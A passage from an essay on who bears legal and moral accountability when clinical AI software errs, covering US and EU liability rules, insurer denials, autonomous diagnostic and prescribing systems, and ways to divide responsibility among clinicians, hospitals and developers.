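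The four criteria give sensible answers in the case of the missed bleed. Only the developer could retrain the model, and it knew the most about the training scans. The hospital decided how many scans the radiologist had to read, and could have found out how often the software missed bleeds there. The radiologist could see the scan, so she is responsible for how she examined it, but not for a software weakness that nobody had told her about.

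The association went further in November, when its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, voted to seek laws protecting doctors from liability for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also says that when a defective AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the doctor.

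A law protecting doctors who decline the software's advice would remove their legal risk in the situation that Bernstein's participants judged most harshly. It would also make it easier for them to reject bad advice, which is one of the main reasons for having a reviewer. But a broad law would also protect a radiologist who ignored a correct alarm because she was in a hurry. Under a narrower law, disagreeing with the software would not in itself be evidence of negligence, but the patient could still prove that the radiologist read the scan carelessly.

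If the software misses 1 bleed in 100, as advertised, it may not count as defective under the rule about defective products, and a court might also find that the radiologist was careful. The patient would then receive nothing. Many medical injuries already go uncompensated, and some countries deal with this outside the courts. New Zealand, for example, has a public scheme that compensates people for treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault.

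In its comments on the government's AI plan, the American Medical Association told the White House that it supports efforts to ensure that liability is "appropriately apportioned" and to limit doctors' liability for AI errors. The association represents doctors, so it is unsurprising that its proposals would reduce their liability. Its argument for matching liability to control is still good, regardless of who makes it.

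A proposal published in *Nature* in July 2026 would assign liability by the size of the AI's role in the decision. A doctor would bear most of the liability when software only reorders her queue, and the developer would bear most of it when software makes the diagnosis alone. The approach is attractive because a company could not sell a system as a replacement for expert judgement and then defend it in court as a mere aid.

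It can be hard to measure how much the software influenced the decision. The software that marked the man's scan as normal officially only advised the radiologist, but if she had 30 seconds for each scan, its answer may have largely determined hers. If a court went by the official description, it would encourage companies to call everything advisory. If it went by actual influence, it would need evidence such as reading times and how often radiologists overruled the software, which the hospital would have but the patient at first would not.

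### The European rules

Fewer than one in ten countries in a World Health Organization survey of its European region had liability standards for AI errors in healthcare, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Two European Union laws will change patients' legal position.

The AI Act imposes duties on companies and organisations but does not itself give injured patients compensation. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems will cover many AI medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and overriding them. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, summarises hospitals' duties under the Act. Hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,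 training and authority, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents.

The requirement for authority would help the ward doctor with the discharge list, since a reviewer whose managers discourage refusals arguably lacks that authority. But these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Medical devices generally belong to the second group, and their existing safety rules continue to apply in the meantime.

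Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, patients have a claim if they can prove that software was defective and caused their injury. They need not prove that the developer was careless. The directive states that software, including AI, is a product, which settles a question that has troubled American courts. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

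The directive also makes a claim easier for the patient to prove. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

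This would let the man with the missed bleed ask for the model's test results on thin bleeds, and a court might not expect him to explain how a neural network overlooked one. The developer's contract with the hospital could not exclude its liability to him. The developer would also remain responsible for updates under its control, so it could not avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared after the sale.

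However, if the hospital's software reached the market in 2024, the older directive would usually apply, unless a later update changed it so much that it counts as a new product. The new directive also leaves claims against doctors and hospitals mostly to national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

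### When the decision is a refusal to pay

Different rules apply when an insurer's software contributes to a denial of care. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including their medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. CMS said in February 2024 that insurers may use an algorithm to help make these decisions, but not one that relies on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances. A predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment for a nursing facility. The insurer must reassess the patient first, and a suitably qualified clinician must review any denial.

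CMS later proposed further rules on insurers' use of AI but did not adopt them in its final rule for 2026. The existing rules are quite demanding as written, but their enforcement is weak and depends mainly on CMS audits and patients' appeals. An insurer's breach of a Medicare rule does not in itself allow a harmed patient to sue for damages, and federal law overrides many state claims. The *Lokken* plaintiffs are therefore relying on their contracts.

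California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional who is competent to judge the clinical issue must make those decisions, taking account of the patient's records and individual circumstances. State regulators can inspect the software.

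The act sets no minimum time for the review, so an insurer could formally comply by having a reviewer sign very quickly, though a reviewer who never opened the notes would struggle to show that she had considered the patient's circumstances. The act does not cover Medicare Advantage or employers that pay for their workers' care directly. KFF reports that eight states passed laws in 2026 limiting insurers' ability to rely only on AI to deny or reduce coverage. The word "only" could let an insurer argue that any human involvement is enough.

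### Systems that act without a clinician

If no clinician reviews an AI system's result, the patient cannot hold a clinician liable for accepting it. The clearest example is the autonomous system for diabetic eye disease that was tested on 900 people and is now sold as LumineticsCore. A nurse or assistant in a primary-care clinic takes the photographs, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should do both.

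An insurer can price this risk because the task is narrow and the error rate is known. Suppose clinics screen 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the disease. In the trial, the system identified 87.2 per cent of such patients, so it would miss about 128. If one missed case in 500 led to a successful claim averaging $500,000, the expected cost would be $128,000, or $12.80 per examination. If it were one in 100, the cost would be $64. Most patients have another screening before they lose any sight, which keeps the number of claims down. (The claim rates and amounts are invented.)

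The maker's promise covers only the software's mistakes when a clinic uses it as instructed. If the system correctly refers a woman to a specialist and the clinic never tells her, her claim is against the clinic. The primary-care doctor is still responsible for noticing problems outside the software's task, such as sudden pain in one eye.

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot is part of a state scheme that can relax certain rules for supervised tests of AI. The system may renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, from a list of about 190 that excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system renewed that class on its own. Doctronic said it had obtained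 malpractice insurance covering the AI.

A check of 250 renewals would probably catch a common fault but miss a rare one. Even if doctors found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. The mistakes most likely to injure someone may also be hard to see in the renewal itself. A man might ask for more of a blood-pressure drug he has taken safely for years, not knowing that his kidneys have begun to fail. A doctor might have insisted on a blood test first. If the system renews the drug without one and he is harmed, his lawyer could argue either that the system fell short of the standard of a competent doctor or that it was a defective product, and a court would have to decide which legal test applies.

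For the injured patient, the insurance may matter more than who is liable. A young company might not have $4 million, and a policy pays only up to its limit and only for the events it covers. A state that allows such a system could require a minimum amount of cover, as many states already do for drivers and some do for doctors.

Professional discipline is harder to replace. According to KFF, the Federation of State Medical Boards began work in October 2026 on recommendations for systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision. Its leaders have argued in the past that doctors should remain accountable for their use of AI. In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, according to the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* A medical board can suspend a doctor who keeps renewing prescriptions without the necessary tests. If software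 does the same with no doctor supervising it, the board has no licence to suspend, and it is up to the company or the officials who run the pilot to stop the renewals.

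## Should clinicians stay accountable, and for what?

Medical associations generally want clinicians to stay accountable for decisions that involve AI, but this could mean any of three jobs, and the usual arguments for accountability do not all support the same one. A clinician might make the decision herself, with the software's output as one piece of evidence. She might review the software's decisions and stop any that look wrong. Or a hospital might name one person to answer for the software. That person would explain its mistakes to patients and get them fixed, but would not see most cases in advance.

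### Taking the patient's side

The most basic argument for keeping clinicians accountable comes from Pellegrino's account of the doctor's promise. A metric describes what a hospital or insurer wants across many patients, but a doctor has promised to care for the individual patient. The 81-year-old woman needs an advocate because the hospital wants to free her bed. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), a federation of national doctors' associations, holds that AI does not diminish physicians' responsibility for "patient welfare and advocacy".

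A clinician can advocate for a patient only if she has the power to refuse to follow software that is optimised for something other than the patient's welfare, as the software behind discharge lists and insurers' forecasts may be. This argument gives less support to having her make every decision. If software could adjust a patient's insulin more safely than the doctor, the doctor's duty to the patient would be a reason to let it.

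### What the patient values

*The Doctor Is Still the Boss in the AI Era* (Tomlin, 2023) quotes the ethicist Virginia Bartlett on a cancer drug with a 15 per cent chance of working. One patient may find that chance well worth taking, while another may find the side effects too burdensome.

Suppose a drug adds 12 months to the lives of the 15 per cent of patients it helps, and makes everyone who takes it ill for a month. The average gain is 1.8 months, so software that maximised survival would recommend it to every patient. A man who wants to be well for his daughter's wedding in three weeks could reasonably refuse it.

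This is the best argument for having a clinician take part in the decision, because a reviewer who sees only a finished recommendation may never ask about the wedding. Truscott (2025), in *When AI Sees, Yet Cannot Judge*, adds that a patient's tone, silence or glance can change a clinician's plan, and that these cues are hard to turn into data. Software may get better at picking them up, and a language model can already ask patients what they want. The argument also doesn't apply to many decisions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, because they don't depend on anyone's values.

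### Someone to question

Truscott argues that somebody has to be accountable for a medical decision, because software cannot be. But he also writes that "not every decision needs a human", and he places accountability with whoever approved handing the decision to software. His argument therefore supports having a named person answer for the decision, even if that person did not see the case beforehand.

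To be useful, the person accountable for a decision must be able to see the records, reverse the decision while there is still time, and get the software changed. Frances Walter, whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing home on the 17th day, would have gained little from an employee who could explain the 16.6-day forecast but not extend her stay. The WMA wants patients to be able to dispute AI recommendations and seek redress, including when an insurer uses AI to decide on coverage.

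### A reason to check

People who bear the consequences of a mistake have a reason to prevent it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Similarly, an AMA policy reported by Nashville Medical News would assign liability for harm from AI to whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm.

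Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students used a computer aid in a simulated flight task. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. What people answer for probably matters too. The ward doctor, for example, has to answer for bed-days through his weekly report.

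But personal consequences give a doctor little reason to check software that is usually right. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, 1 error in 10 leads to a complaint or a claim, and each of those costs the doctor $50,000 in money and lost time. Her average loss is $5 per case. If checking catches 40 per cent of the errors, it saves her $2 per case. But if each check takes three minutes and her time is worth $200 an hour, it costs her $10.

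Most doctors would check without this calculation, because they care about their patients. A company is more likely to make it. If the same software runs a million times a year and the developer has to pay the same claims, the developer loses $5 million a year and would save $2.5 million by halving the error rate. The incentive argument therefore supports holding clinicians accountable for errors they can easily spot, and developers for the overall error rate.

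### Licences and medical boards

A medical board can restrict a doctor's practice, suspend her licence or order her to retrain before she harms another patient, whereas a court compensates one patient, often years later. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024) made human accountability one of the main themes of its guidance on AI. According to JD Supra, the FSMB holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and expects scrutiny to increase as a tool comes closer to practising medicine, with administrative software at the low end of the scale and clinical decision support at the high end.

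This argument requires a licensed person to be accountable, but not necessarily the clinician treating the patient. If 500 doctors use the same faulty software and a board suspends one of them, the other 499 keep using it. The board might achieve more by questioning the medical director who approved the software. It generally has no authority over the developer, so it can act against a doctor's licence to punish misuse but has little power to get the software fixed.

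### The nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water, when it had too little. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

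In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and just over four minutes later the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, which gave them little practice at recovering from a stall.

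Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious errors. She also thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot be, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects to stopping the inquiry at the nearest person. The NHS representative who called the false angina diagnosis in London "a one-off case of human error" seems to have done something similar.

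She also describes a case in which the operators mostly escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians' only sign of the overdoses was patients' complaints of pain, and the fault had been traced to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. The case suggests that vaguely warning doctors that a clinical AI tool "may be less accurate for some patients" makes it easier to blame them, because they had notice, even if the warning doesn't help them tell which patients those are.

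Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about English law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They worry that clinicians will draw liability away from AI as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Tom Lawton, who leads clinical AI at the Bradford hospitals, declared his own potential liability as a competing interest.

Their argument depends on which claim is easier to prove. To sue the developer, an English patient has to find and prove a defect in opaque software, and software supplied without hardware may not count as a product. Suing the doctor for negligence takes less evidence. The hospital usually pays, but only after a finding that its doctor was at fault. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute, but would have to prove that the developer was also liable, and the contract may rule out a contribution.

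Lawton and colleagues also note that some clinicians develop depression or post-traumatic stress after an incident that harms a patient. Clinicians often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is hard if nobody can explain the software's mistake.

They predict that many clinicians will refuse the risk and switch the software off. Others might follow every recommendation, or order extra tests to protect themselves. These predictions are plausible. The AMA's annual survey (AMA, 2026) found that 81 per cent of American doctors use AI in their work, up from 38 per cent in 2023. This is only a weak test of whether doctors will switch the software off, because the most common uses were summarising research and writing notes, where a doctor has less to fear. The doctors surveyed ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would build their trust.

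These objections are strong against blaming a clinician for faults she could not detect, but she may still owe the patient an explanation.

### If the software does better alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House adviser on health policy, and three co-authors raise a different objection in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform doctors, with or without AI's help, at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Emanuel thinks doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). If he is right, some patients will die because a clinician had to be involved.

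Two authors have a financial interest in the question. Vinod Khosla invests in AI companies, and Neal Khosla co-founded Curai Health, which uses AI to provide primary care.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that many of the studies behind such claims used simulated patients and measured steps in care, such as whether a doctor ordered the right test. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial is evidence against assuming that improving a proxy, such as documentation, improves care. It does not show how AI would have done alone, because the clinicians were working with it.

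The objection is more convincing where there are too few clinicians. Suppose 10,000 people in a region have high blood pressure and its doctors can treat 6,000 of them, bringing it under control in 70 per cent, or 4,200 people. If software working alone managed only 60 per cent of the other 4,000, it would still help 2,400 more. Emanuel and his co-authors quote the physician Robert Wachter, who describes AI-only care as medicine's "economy class". For those 4,000 people, the alternative is no treatment. (A government could also use the software as an excuse not to hire the missing doctors, and the calculation ignores that.)

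Clinicians also have interests of their own. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation gains by overruling software that advises against surgery. The associations that want a physician to review AI represent people whose work such a rule protects. These interests are a reason to ask clinicians to record why they overrule software, and to have a colleague with nothing to gain review some of those reasons.

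### A repeat prescription

Suppose software decides 10,000 renewals of a blood-pressure tablet for patients whose recent tests were normal, and gets 20 wrong. A doctor would need about 830 hours to decide them all herself at five minutes each.

Reviewing the software's decisions at one minute each would take 167 hours. If she matched the doctor in the earlier invented example, who caught 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overturned 4 per cent of correct outputs, she would catch 8 mistakes and delay about 400 correct decisions, and some patients would run out of tablets while they waited.

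It seems best here to make a named person accountable for the software. That person could set it to refer anyone with an overdue or abnormal test to a clinician, and could investigate every serious complaint and switch the software off if a pattern emerged. Checking a random sample would catch few errors, because on average only one renewal in 500 would contain one. Patients could still ask for a clinician, including the few who want to discuss whether to keep taking the drug.

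### Chest pain

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered Emanuel with a harder example, asking whether anyone would really want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their reluctance doesn't show which arrangement would save more lives.

Suppose 1,000 people arrive with chest pain and 50 of them are having a heart attack. The software would keep 300 for further tests, including 49 of the 50, and send 700 home. A doctor reviews every case, again correcting 40 per cent of the errors and overturning 4 per cent of the correct decisions.

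| | Heart attacks sent home | Others kept unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1 | 251 |
| Doctor can overrule it either way | 2.6 | 179 |
| Doctor can only keep more patients | 0.6 | 279 |

If the doctor can overrule the software either way, she spares 72 people a needless stay but sends home more patients with heart attacks than the software would. If she can only overrule it to keep more patients in hospital, fewer heart attacks are missed, but 28 more people stay unnecessarily. The figures are invented, and a real doctor would probably overrule the software on fewer of the obvious heart attacks. But the example shows that which way a doctor can overrule the software can matter as much as whether she can overrule it at all.

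A hospital could require a second doctor to agree before anyone sends home a patient the software recommends keeping. Doctors would still make the final decision, but they would be less likely to make the most dangerous mistake, which is wrongly sending a patient home. Alternatively, a doctor could decide from the start, using the software's estimate as one piece of evidence. Whether she should depends on how many heart attacks she would miss that way, which the hospital would have to measure on similar patients.

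Naming someone to answer for the software is not enough here. That person could explain a death to the family, but nobody would have examined the man before he went home. A clinician also has to speak to the patients the software would keep in hospital. A patient who cares for a disabled wife may want to know how likely a heart attack is before he agrees to stay the night, and he has the right to leave.

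### Three ways to divide accountability

Clinicians have traditionally made the final decision, and the World Medical Association's current text, adopted in October 2025 to replace one from 2019, keeps that arrangement. It requires a licensed physician to review AI outputs and retain final authority over them before they affect care. Final responsibility for diagnosis, indication (whether a treatment is called for) and therapy "must always lie with the physician".

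The same text says legal accountability should be "shared and proportional", without "defaulting to a single actor alone". It also accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks, provided that humans remain accountable. These passages are hard to reconcile. If a physician must review every output, the AI does no task independently, and if she always bears final responsibility, it is unclear what responsibility the others share. The most sensible reading is probably that the physician answers to the patient for the care, while developers and hospitals bear their share of the liability.

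Whether the person must be a physician is also debatable. According to WHPA's *EB158 Individual Statement*, the WMA has asked for "licensed health professionals" to retain final clinical authority. It was speaking for a group that includes nurses, pharmacists, dentists and physiotherapists as well as doctors. A pharmacist could probably supervise the blood-pressure renewals at least as well as a hospital doctor.

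Sharing responsibility by degree of control is fairer. The AMA's October 2026 framework takes this approach. Its first questions are what clinical function the software performs, what evidence shows that it can, and what happens if it fails. The provider decides what the software may do and who oversees it only after these are answered. Kallur quotes the framework's central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". The provider can change the software's authority as the evidence changes.

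The October framework is in some tension with a principle the AMA's delegates had adopted in June. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports the principle that AI should be an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker. The October framework is more flexible and seems better suited to software that handles routine renewals well but has not been shown to handle chest pain well.

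When accountability is shared, each party may blame the others, and the patient may have to take legal action against several of them to find out what happened. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes assigning duties in advance for each stage of a system's life, from design and purchase to monitoring and correction, with a process for investigating incidents and telling patients about them.

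Holding developers responsible makes sense when software acts without a clinician, and the AMA has long supported doing so in those cases. Under the policy reported by Nashville Medical News, whoever mandates the use of AI should bear all applicable liability. That rule could apply to a hospital that never formally orders its doctors to follow the discharge list but reports each refusal to their managers.

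A developer can improve the software for every patient, but cannot know that a particular patient lives up two flights of stairs. Holding the developer responsible also does little good if hospitals avoid autonomous systems. epocrates notes that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules assume a supervising human. Companies therefore have a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge even when she adds nothing.

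### What a clinician needs first

Whichever arrangement a hospital chooses, it is unfair to blame a clinician for a decision she had no real chance to make well.

Clinicians need to know what the software was built to predict, what it leaves out and how often it is wrong for patients like theirs. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked equivalent information. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a clinician using a diabetes system that is less accurate for some ethnic groups, without knowing anything about its training data. They would prefer software that predicts the result of each treatment, such as the chance of a heart attack, and leaves the recommendation to the clinician and patient. This could give clinicians a more useful role, but a forecast can also become an instruction if managers expect staff to follow it.

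An accountable clinician also needs time. Lawton and colleagues report that in many Tesla crashes the Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, which left the driver responsible for a car he could not stop. Doctors rarely have so little time, but they too need enough to act on what they are responsible for. If the discharge list has eight patients and each needs ten minutes, the ward doctor needs 80 minutes. A hospital that allows only 30 must shorten the list, find another doctor or accept that nobody will check most of the names. Truscott advises redesigning work that leaves too little time for judgement.

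Doctors have to be able to override a recommendation in practice. If agreeing takes one click but refusing takes a form and a phone call to the bed manager, the hospital has made refusing difficult even though its policy allows it. The doctor should also be able to act on a refusal, for example by keeping the woman in her bed until Thursday without having to find another bed for the next patient himself.

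Finally, the hospital must not punish clinicians for departing from the system's forecast. The 1 per cent target that STAT reported at naviHealth and the ward doctor's weekly report would both fail this condition. The WMA says nobody should reuse data about clinicians to penalise them or set unrealistic performance quotas.

Managers still need a way to deal with a doctor who refuses every discharge out of caution or habit. They could ask another clinician to read a sample of his reasons, including some from cases where he agreed with the software, and compare his patients' outcomes with those of similar patients elsewhere.

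If the hospital met these conditions and the ward doctor never asked who would be at home, he should answer for that, and it may be fair to blame him. If the hospital gave him four minutes and reported his last three refusals, he should still explain to the woman what he did, but most of the blame belongs to the people who set the schedule and ordered the report.
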